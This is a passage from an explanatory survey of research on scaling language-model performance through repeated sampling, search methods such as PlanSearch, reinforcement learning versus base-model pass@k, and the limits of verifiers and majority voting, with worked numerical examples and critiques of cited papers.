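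*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) models this directly by assuming that the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that can put a lot of weight near either end. The table applies this model to the SWE-bench figures, taking the scores at 1 and 250 samples as given, and compares what each account predicts at other sample counts.

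| Samples | All faults equally hard | Brown and colleagues' formula | Beta distribution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 58% | 27% | 29% | 29.6% |
| 250 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 76% | 72% | (not run) |

In the beta distribution that matches these scores, about half of the faults have less than a 1% chance of being fixed by any one sample.

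This also explains the shape of the curve. For a single problem, the chance that every sample fails is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. The easy problems are therefore solved almost at once, and the remaining failures come from harder and harder problems. As a result, the failure rate averaged over all problems shrinks only as a power of k. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate would be 1/(k+1). Kazdan and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that, for large k, the scaling depends almost entirely on how many problems have success probabilities near zero. Brown and colleagues' formula behaves the same way when c is close to 1, because −log c is then nearly equal to the failure rate.

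It is risky to extend either curve far. To fix 75% of the SWE-bench faults, the formula says about 7,000 samples and the beta distribution says about 26,000, although the two agree exactly at 250. Kazdan and colleagues list several reasons why fitting a line to pass@k goes wrong. The points on the line all reuse the same samples, some are much noisier than others, and the trend at small k can hide a slower one that takes over later. Their own method fits the beta distribution to the raw counts of successes. Tested against 10,000 real samples per problem, it predicted at least as well as the older methods for every model and budget they tried. (They also apply it to attempts to make a model produce harmful output, since an attacker can retry as well.)

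### What a better model is worth in samples

A developer can spend money on more samples or on a better model. Brown and colleagues compared the two on SWE-bench Lite using 2024 prices. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80. One attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The comparison relies on unit tests to pick the working fix out of five, and many tasks don't have such tests.

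They also compared two sizes of Llama 3 using the same amount of computation. On three sets of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model always solved more than the 70-billion-parameter one, because it could make many more attempts. On competitive programming, the larger model nearly always did better. So the number of extra samples needed to make up for a weaker model depends on the task.

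It may also depend on how many samples the developer already draws. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained a large family of models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to training and sampling together:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Q is pass@k, C is the computation used to train the model, and k is the number of samples. The other four symbols are constants fitted to the benchmark. A sets the overall level, α gives the effect of training when only one sample is drawn, β relates to the effect of sampling, and δ describes how training and sampling interact. The left-hand side falls as Q rises, so effects that raise Q are negative.

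The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

−log Q = A · C^α · k^(β + δ log C)

When C is fixed, this is Brown and colleagues' law with β + δ log C as the exponent b. Krajewski and colleagues found that this exponent becomes more negative as training computation grows, so each doubling of samples reduces −log Q by a larger fraction for a better-trained model. They fitted the formula to results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using smaller models and up to 32 samples. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by about 3 percentage points on average.

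Here is what the interaction can do. Their fits for a single sample on HumanEval give about 20% for a model trained with 10^21 operations and about 34% for one trained with ten times as many. Suppose the exponents on k are −0.3 for the smaller model and −0.4 for the larger. (These two values are assumed for illustration.)

| Samples from the larger model | Larger model's pass@k | Smaller model's pass@k | Samples the smaller model needs to match the larger |
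|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 20% | 4 |
| 10 | 65% | 44% | 80 |
| 100 | 84% | 66% | 1,800 |

If the exponents were equal, the smaller model would always need four times as many samples. With the interaction, the multiple grows from 4 to 8 to 18. The size of Krajewski and colleagues' models grows with the square root of training computation, so each sample from the larger model takes about 3.2 times as much computation as one from the smaller model. On these numbers, the smaller model is nearly as efficient as the larger one for a single answer but much less efficient for a large search.

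When Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had curves of the same shape, shifted sideways. If so, switching to a better model would raise pass@k as much as multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor, however many samples are drawn. This conflicts less than it seems to with Krajewski and colleagues' finding, because their exponent can change even when the shape of the curve doesn't. For example, if all problems are equally hard and p is 1%, ten samples raise pass@k to 9.6%, and the exponent over that range is −0.29. If p is 10%, ten samples raise it to 65%, and the exponent is −0.73. The better model starts further along the same curve, where it is steeper. Krajewski and colleagues' derivation also treats every problem as equally hard, and they say that the link to a mixture of difficulties is still open.

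Their models had also gone through only the initial stage of training. Later stages can change how much repeated sampling helps, partly by changing how varied the samples are.

### Searching over ideas

Two hundred samples are much less useful if they all contain the same mistake. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) argues that this usually happens, because a model asked repeatedly for a program tends to change small details and keep the faulty idea.

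The first experiment tested how much a program's success depends on the idea behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote five ideas for each of 75 programming problems that it solved sometimes but not always, then wrote 25 programs from each idea. The success rates for individual ideas clustered towards 0% and 100%, so the choice of idea largely determined whether a program worked. In another test, a hint of only ten tokens from a correct solution raised the model's success rate considerably.

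Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the ideas. It first prompts the model for observations about the problem, such as "use binary search", and usually gets three to six. It then forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one, so four observations make 11 combinations. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the program combines those in the same way. With four new observations each time, there are now 121 combinations. The model turns each one into a plan in ordinary language. After being told that the plan is wrong, the model criticises it and writes another, which brings the total to 242. Finally, the model translates each plan into pseudocode and then into Python. Many of the observations are false, but this doesn't matter much because they are meant to lead the model to plans it wouldn't otherwise have tried.

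Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler method, IdeaSearch, which asks the model for a plan and then for the code, with no observations. The table gives results on competition problems from LiveCodeBench published after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended.

| Model | 1 ordinary sample | 200 ordinary samples | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
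| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

(The paper's summary sets Claude's 77.0% beside 41.4% and 60.6%, but those are the best scores of any non-reasoning model, and they belong to DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o.)

With 200 samples, PlanSearch raised Claude's score by 21 points over ordinary sampling. About 15 of those points came from writing down an idea first, and about 7 from the observations. Part of the 15 could come from better guidance, because a model that reasons before it writes code may write better code. However, PlanSearch often lowered the score for a single sample, including Claude's, so most of the gain with 200 samples must come from the candidates being more varied.

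Wang and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose one system solves three problems with probabilities 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another solves them with probabilities 5%, 10% and 25%. With one sample per problem, the first system solves 53% of the problems on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 samples per problem, the first solves only 67%, because it still rarely solves the hardest problem, while the second solves 84%.

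The comparison holds the number of programs fixed, but not the computation. PlanSearch used about 1,428 tokens per program and ordinary sampling about 244, so 200 PlanSearch programs took as many tokens as roughly 1,170 ordinary ones. When Wang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, PlanSearch did better only above about 10,000 tokens per problem, which is enough for 7 of its programs or 41 ordinary ones, so ordinary sampling is the better choice for a small search.

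GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of programs and judged whether both used the same idea. The diversity score is the share of pairs judged to use different ideas. If 40 programs are split evenly between two ideas, the score is about 0.5. If 39 share one idea and one uses the other, the score is 0.05, although a simple count would find two ideas in both cases.

The score correlated strongly with the relative gain from 1 sample to 200, across models, methods and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues conclude that diversity accurately predicts how much a search will gain. That is a little too strong, because relative gain also rises when the single-sample score falls. If a method scores 70% with 200 samples, lowering its single-sample score from 40% to 35% raises its relative gain from 75% to 100%, even though it solves no more problems with 200 samples. PlanSearch lowers single-sample scores fairly often,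 which may account for some of the correlation. The absolute scores in the table are better evidence.

PlanSearch barely improved the results of o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Ordinary sampling had already brought it to 90.8%, which left little room for improvement, and Wang and colleagues suggest that adding one search method on top of another also brings diminishing returns. Current models are far stronger than any in the table and most resemble o1-mini, so the large gains for the other four may not carry over to them. Testing o1-mini on a harder benchmark would show whether it gained so little because the problems were too easy or because PlanSearch adds few useful ideas to those it already finds.

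Wang and colleagues think the lasting fix is to train models for variety instead of prompting for it, and *Vector Policy Optimization* later took this approach.

### A new idea or another attempt

Ordinary sampling and PlanSearch both follow a procedure fixed in advance. A program that can test its answers as it goes could instead choose after each failure whether to go wider by trying a new idea or deeper by working further on one it already has.

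Whether to try a new idea or write another program from the old one depends on how often a right idea leads to a working program. Suppose one idea in five is right, and a right idea produces working code 90% of the time. A new idea then has an 18% chance of success. After one failed program, the chance that the old idea was right drops from 20% to 2.4%, so another program based on it has only about a 2% chance of working. The search should move to a new idea at once. But if solutions are so hard to implement that a right idea works only 10% of the time, one failure is weak evidence against the idea. A new idea has a 2% chance and another attempt at the old one has 1.8%, and the second attempt takes less computation because the idea is already written. Wang and colleagues found that success rates cluster near 0% and 100%, which puts their competition problems closer to the first case. Long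 software tasks may be closer to the second because they offer many chances for error.

Revising a failed program is a different kind of deeper search, because the model can learn from the failure. PlanSearch includes a weak form of revision, in which the model is told that its plan is wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed this step and ran the rest of the procedure twice to keep the number of programs the same, the results changed little. This doesn't tell us much about revision in general, since the model wasn't told what had gone wrong and the plan may even have been right. An error message from a failed test could help much more. The pass@k formulas can't predict how much, because they assume that every attempt is a fresh draw. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude self-criticism and code repair for that reason.

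Even the simplest adaptive rule, stopping when the tests pass, saves many attempts. Under the beta distribution fitted to the SWE-bench figures, a program allowed 250 attempts per fault would use about 125 on average and still fix 56% of faults. About 110 of those 125 go to faults it never fixes. Giving up on these early would help, but a fault with a 1% chance of success per attempt remains unfixed after 100 attempts more than a third of the time, and until an attempt succeeds, it looks exactly like one the model can't fix.

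## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model's solutions

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas repeated sampling only gives it more attempts. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust it so that correct answers become more likely. After this training, a model usually solves more problems on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts.

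For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this an outcome-level reward because the verifier scores only the complete answer, not the steps leading to it.

The training algorithm then compares the answers with one another. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, calculates a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. The algorithm makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and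 the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of answers includes both right and wrong ones. If each of G answers is right with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1−p)^G − p^G. With groups of eight, that is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and less than 0.1% when p is 1 in 10,000. The model therefore learns quickly from problems it sometimes solves and very slowly from those it almost never solves.

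### Likelier solutions or new ones

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give formal definitions of the two things that training might do. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use at most T rounds of interaction with an environment, such as T searches of a document collection. With T = 0 it is ordinary pass@k. The *capability boundary* of a policy π is the set of problems

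B_T(π) = { q : lim PASS@(k,T)(q, π) > 0 as k → ∞ }

which means every problem q that the model would eventually solve if it could keep trying forever. Training achieves *capability expansion* if the trained model's set contains a problem that the base model's set lacks. It achieves an *efficiency improvement* on a problem in both sets if the trained model is more likely to solve it in one attempt. The second effect is often called sharpening. It improves guidance over candidate plans that the base model could already produce, while expansion would bring new plans into the search.

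Taken literally, the definition leaves almost no room for expansion. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts the base model would write every possible answer, and its boundary would contain every problem with a finite solution. Sampling software often discards unlikely tokens, however, which puts some answers out of reach. In practice, researchers test a fixed number of attempts, and the model may still be able to solve a problem that it fails every time. The table uses a formula from Cai and colleagues to show how high the success rate could be after a run of failures, with 95% confidence.

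| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

If a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed 64 times, the base model might still have an average success rate of 1 in 50 on that problem.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models were mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23.8% of the problems on its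 first attempt before reinforcement learning and 28.1% after. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about 50% and the trained model 42.8%. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

A problem-by-problem comparison on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, found that the base model could solve almost every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems that only the trained model solved was between 0 and 1%.

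More recent models show the same pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models and tested them on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows pass@k.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
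| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

Part of the explanation is probably the loss of variety in answers that *Vector Policy Optimization* attributes to ordinary reinforcement learning. In 16 answers to the same problem, the smaller base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model wrote 3.2.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, identified 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved after training. They then drew 64 random samples from the base model for each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, and 78% of them within eight samples.

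That result fits the sharpening account but is a weak test of it. The base model's random samples were already right 23.5% of the time on these problems, so it could solve most of them given several attempts. A stronger test would use problems the base model had failed hundreds of times.

### Training that seemed to reach further

*ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from narrowing its range of answers too early, they penalised it for drifting away from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. On some tasks, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts tested, up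 to 256. It also learned to solve some puzzles that the base model had failed every time. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the base model was already fairly good, the trained model did no better or even worse when given many attempts.

The base model was trained mainly on reasoning generated by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. It may have failed some unfamiliar puzzles because it gave answers in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning would fix that quickly, and the resulting rise in pass@k would look like a new ability.

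Cai and colleagues tried to get models to learn from problems that were too hard for them. They put five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through three rounds of training. In each round, they first sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the ones the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's written solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems. Finally, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

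On AIME and MATH-500, the curriculum, which combined a teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Average pass@1 also rose for all five models. The teacher's solutions included a check halfway through and a look at an alternative method, and may have taught the models to use steps that their own samples rarely contained. Since reinforcement learning alone brought no average gain at 256 attempts, the teacher's guidance probably supplied some of the new solutions. But results varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning alone raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did (33.3%). Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't separate the contributions of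 the two.

The size of the gain is also doubtful. The paper reports that, before training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a pass@1 of 0% and a pass@256 of 16.7% on AIME 2024, although DeepSeek reports that the model solves about 86% of those problems on single attempts. A short limit on answer length would explain the gap, and training could then have helped simply by teaching the model to finish sooner. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, pass@1 after the curriculum is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another, though both are far above the base model's 17.7%.

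Zhai and colleagues tested an agent that can search for information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it on questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" The agent has to find the director's name in one search before using it in the next. They trained a second copy to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. Each model made 64 attempts at 100 test questions, with up to five searches per attempt.

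| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 64 attempts | Different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 77% | 40.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% | 45.5 |
| Imitating experts | 27.4% | 73% | 14.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning was slightly behind with one attempt and ahead with many, which reverses the usual pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's capability boundary on tasks that require several dependent steps.

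The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new solutions is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that the trained model didn't. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, each model solved three that the other didn't, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The evidence that reinforcement learning outperforms imitation is stronger. Reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning didn't. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Imitation also cut the variety of searches by almost two-thirds, so expert examples can narrow a model's range as well as extend it.

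Zhai and colleagues describe something closer to sharpening than to expansion: training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had and added few new ones. On the five questions gained through training, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for the second search. They tested only one model, with one search tool and ten paragraphs to search for each question.

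### What the gain consists of

Pass@1 can rise even if a model's reasoning hasn't improved, because most tests limit the number of tokens in an answer and a model that runs out scores zero. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separated this effect from the others by comparing 20 publicly released models to the models they were trained from. The released models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the starting models all reasoned at length before answering.

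Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers within the limit. *Reliability* is the gain from getting a larger share of completed answers right. *Reach* is the gain from problems on which the starting model completed all eight samples and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, so it scores 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 55% of those right, so it scores 44%. Ignoring any change in the range of problems the model can solve, finishing more answers accounts for 11 of the 14 points gained (20% × 55%), and getting more of the finished answers right accounts for the other 3 (60% × 5%).

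With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models could solve many of the same problems with more tokens. Yang selected problems on which training had helped at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

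Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits long enough for the starting model to nearly always finish. On physics problems, these models gained an average of about 3 points from reliability and almost nothing from finishing. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even the two training methods that gave the model hints or extra knowledge added at most 1.8 points of reach.

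Yang also checked 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them with 56 more samples. Another 22 dropped out when Yang generated the answers again, and 9 differed only in how the model had written the answer. That left 3 problems, and a second batch of 23 added 2 more, so 5 of the 144 apparent gains remained after checking.

A later version of the ProRL model was among the 20 models. At the 8,000-token limit it had trained with, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more of its answers. Longer training didn't reliably extend reach either, since the number of training steps was barely correlated with a stricter measure of reach across the models (0.13). But Yang tested physics and mathematics, while *ProRL* claimed its clearest successes on logic puzzles. The stricter measure also excludes any problem the starting model never solved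 if it ran out of tokens even once in eight attempts. Counting such problems would raise the ProRL model's reach to 6.7 points. And since the starting models had mostly learned from stronger models' reasoning, they may have had less left to discover than an ordinary base model would.

Answer format can also account for much of a gain. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and gave it a strict score, which required the right answer inside a particular pair of tags, and a lenient score, which required only the right answer. After brief training, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. They also raised the base model's strict score to 19.2% without training, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that corresponded to features such as line breaks and mathematical delimiters. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps,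 the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run improved the answers themselves. They compared only single answers, so it remains unclear whether this improvement came from sharpening.

### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues measured which of a trained model's token choices improve its answers. They had the 4-billion-parameter base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token whenever it differed from the base model's. This happened for about 4% of tokens. Pass@1 on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model on its own, so the substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain.

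The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model begin with just "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" where the trained model typically used it, the score fell to 4.5%. With the same opening, using the base model's own first choice of token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%. The trained model's advantage therefore depends on choosing the right token at those points, not on a general habit of pausing or being more decisive.

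The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base model and the trained model each solved about 61%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Results were similar with the larger Qwen3 model. So a system can keep the better choices that training produces while losing less variety. The method needs more computation than either model alone because it runs both for every token. Nearly all the detailed tests used the smaller model on problems from a single competition.

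If training mostly sharpens, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and sampling in proportion to the result. With a power of 4, for example, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power differs from making each next token more predictable. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 30%, and another leads to ten answers with 7% each. Making the next token more predictable favours the second opening, because its total probability is 70%. Raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power favours the first by about 34 to 1. The program can't list every answer, so it writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point,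 and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. This method needs neither training nor a verifier, but it uses many more tokens per answer.

Karan and Du reported that their method came close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500. When Zhang and colleagues tested it there, it raised pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three models, only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On AIME it had no consistent benefit, and more answers repeated themselves or ended without a result. With eight samples per problem, the smaller Qwen3 model solved 400 of the 500 MATH problems with the method and 408 with ordinary sampling, so the method raised pass@1 without increasing the number of problems solved. Better search using the base model's own probabilities helps when those probabilities roughly favor correct answers. On harder problems, training adds information from the verifier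 that the probabilities don't contain.

### When a reachable solution is useful

The results at large k show that a base model can often produce a right answer, but that answer may be too rare to be useful. If a problem has a success rate of one in a million and each attempt takes about 3,000 tokens, the first success takes about three billion tokens on average. Training that raised the rate to one in 100 would count as sharpening under the formal definition, but it would make the search 10,000 times shorter. A user with a budget of 1,000 attempts would go from almost certain failure to almost certain success, if a verifier could recognise the right answer.

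Reinforcement learning alone would have trouble making that improvement, because it needs a success to reinforce. If the model makes eight attempts per group, a one-in-a-million success appears about once in 125,000 groups, and the whole training run by Zhai and colleagues had 2,000 groups. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one, but experiments this small can't show much about how far that could go with longer training. The largest model in the controlled comparisons above has 32 billion parameters, and AI companies train much larger models for much longer.

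Lucky guesses distort the comparison in the other direction. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be right by accident. In 16 attempts per problem, the smaller Qwen3 base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Some of the base models' recovery at large k may therefore come from luck.

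Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On 24 of 25 school-level problems that their base model rarely solved, at least one sample reached the answer by valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are rare. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion by counting an answer as correct only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The result depends on a judge that can make mistakes, but it weakens the case that base models really catch up on such problems.

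Whether training counts as sharpening or expansion also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete any one step within a few dozen attempts, but it will complete the whole task only once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes the whole task 35% of the time. Training has only sharpened the model's performance on each step, but this counts as expansion on the whole task, which the base model would not complete in any practical number of attempts. This may be why the agent experiment seemed to show new abilities even though the agent's strategies had hardly changed.

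### A hand-designed search and a better-trained model

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares more training with a more elaborate search on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI first entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming, with a hand-designed search. The system divided each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups with a learned scorer and other checks, and submitted the best candidates in turn.

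With 50 submissions per problem, this system scored 213 points, at about the 49th percentile of contestants. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The model had therefore written programs worth many more points than those the search selected for the 50 submissions.

OpenAI later ran o3, a newer model trained with more reinforcement learning, on the same problems. It had o3 write about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, without using the grouping or the learned scorer. o3 scored 396 points. On Codeforces, a programming website that rates contestants, o1-ioi was rated 1,807 on its own and 2,214 with the hand-designed strategy, while o3 reached 2,724 without that strategy.

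The strategy clearly helped the model it was built for, but further training helped more and made most of the strategy unnecessary. It is uncertain how much of that came from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI didn't publish the models' sizes or training compute. It also didn't publish pass@k for o3's base model, so the comparison can't show whether o3's solutions were new or ones the base model could already produce, only less often. o3 still drew about 1,000 samples per problem. Some of the engineers' hand-built methods also reappeared in o3's own reasoning. On some problems, it first wrote a slow, simple program and compared its outputs with a faster program's before answering.

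## Picking the right candidate

On the Olympiad problems, o1-ioi wrote programs that would have scored far more points than the ones it submitted. A larger pool of candidates helps only if the system can recognise the good ones. Its verifier can accept a wrong candidate (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*).

### One right answer in a hundred

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts, and its verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has about a 17% chance of being correct.

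Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the chance of submitting a right answer when a system draws N candidates and picks at random among those the verifier accepts:

(a/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is correct. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0595.

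| Candidates drawn | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.8% |

Drawing more samples can't raise accuracy above a/s. That limit would rise to 67% with a verifier that accepted only 0.5% of wrong answers, or to 69% with the original verifier and a policy that was right 10% of the time. A better policy can therefore make up for a poor verifier.

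False negatives do less harm. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the ceiling is 100%, and rejecting half of the right answers only means drawing about twice as many candidates. In the example, though, the same rejection rate would lower the ceiling from 17% to 9%, because false positives would outnumber the accepted right answers by even more.

### Checkers, tests and votes

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so it has no false positives. Unit tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, so they can pass a program that fails on others. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted ones with a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many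 models, the share that were right was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it with any number of attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Iyengar found that a stronger model's *wrong* programs are more likely to pass. Its passing programs can still be more likely to be right, because it writes fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 69% of its passing programs are right. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong programs pass, 96% of its passing programs are right.

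Retrying can also do harm if a faulty program is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and scored submitting nothing as 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, it was best not to use some weak models at all.

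Tests also reject some correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and for 35 of the problems, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same fix, although leaving those problems out barely changed the gains from repeated sampling.

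Answers to mathematical word problems often can't be checked by running a program. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer with the highest score from a *reward model* (a network trained to score answers), and counting votes weighted by those scores. The accuracy of all three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct sample (pass@k) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from choosing the correct answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

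Voting levels off because it picks the most common answer, which may be wrong. If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji et al., 2025) proved that even weighting the votes with a perfectly accurate scorer can fail, because common wrong answers can still outweigh a rare right one.

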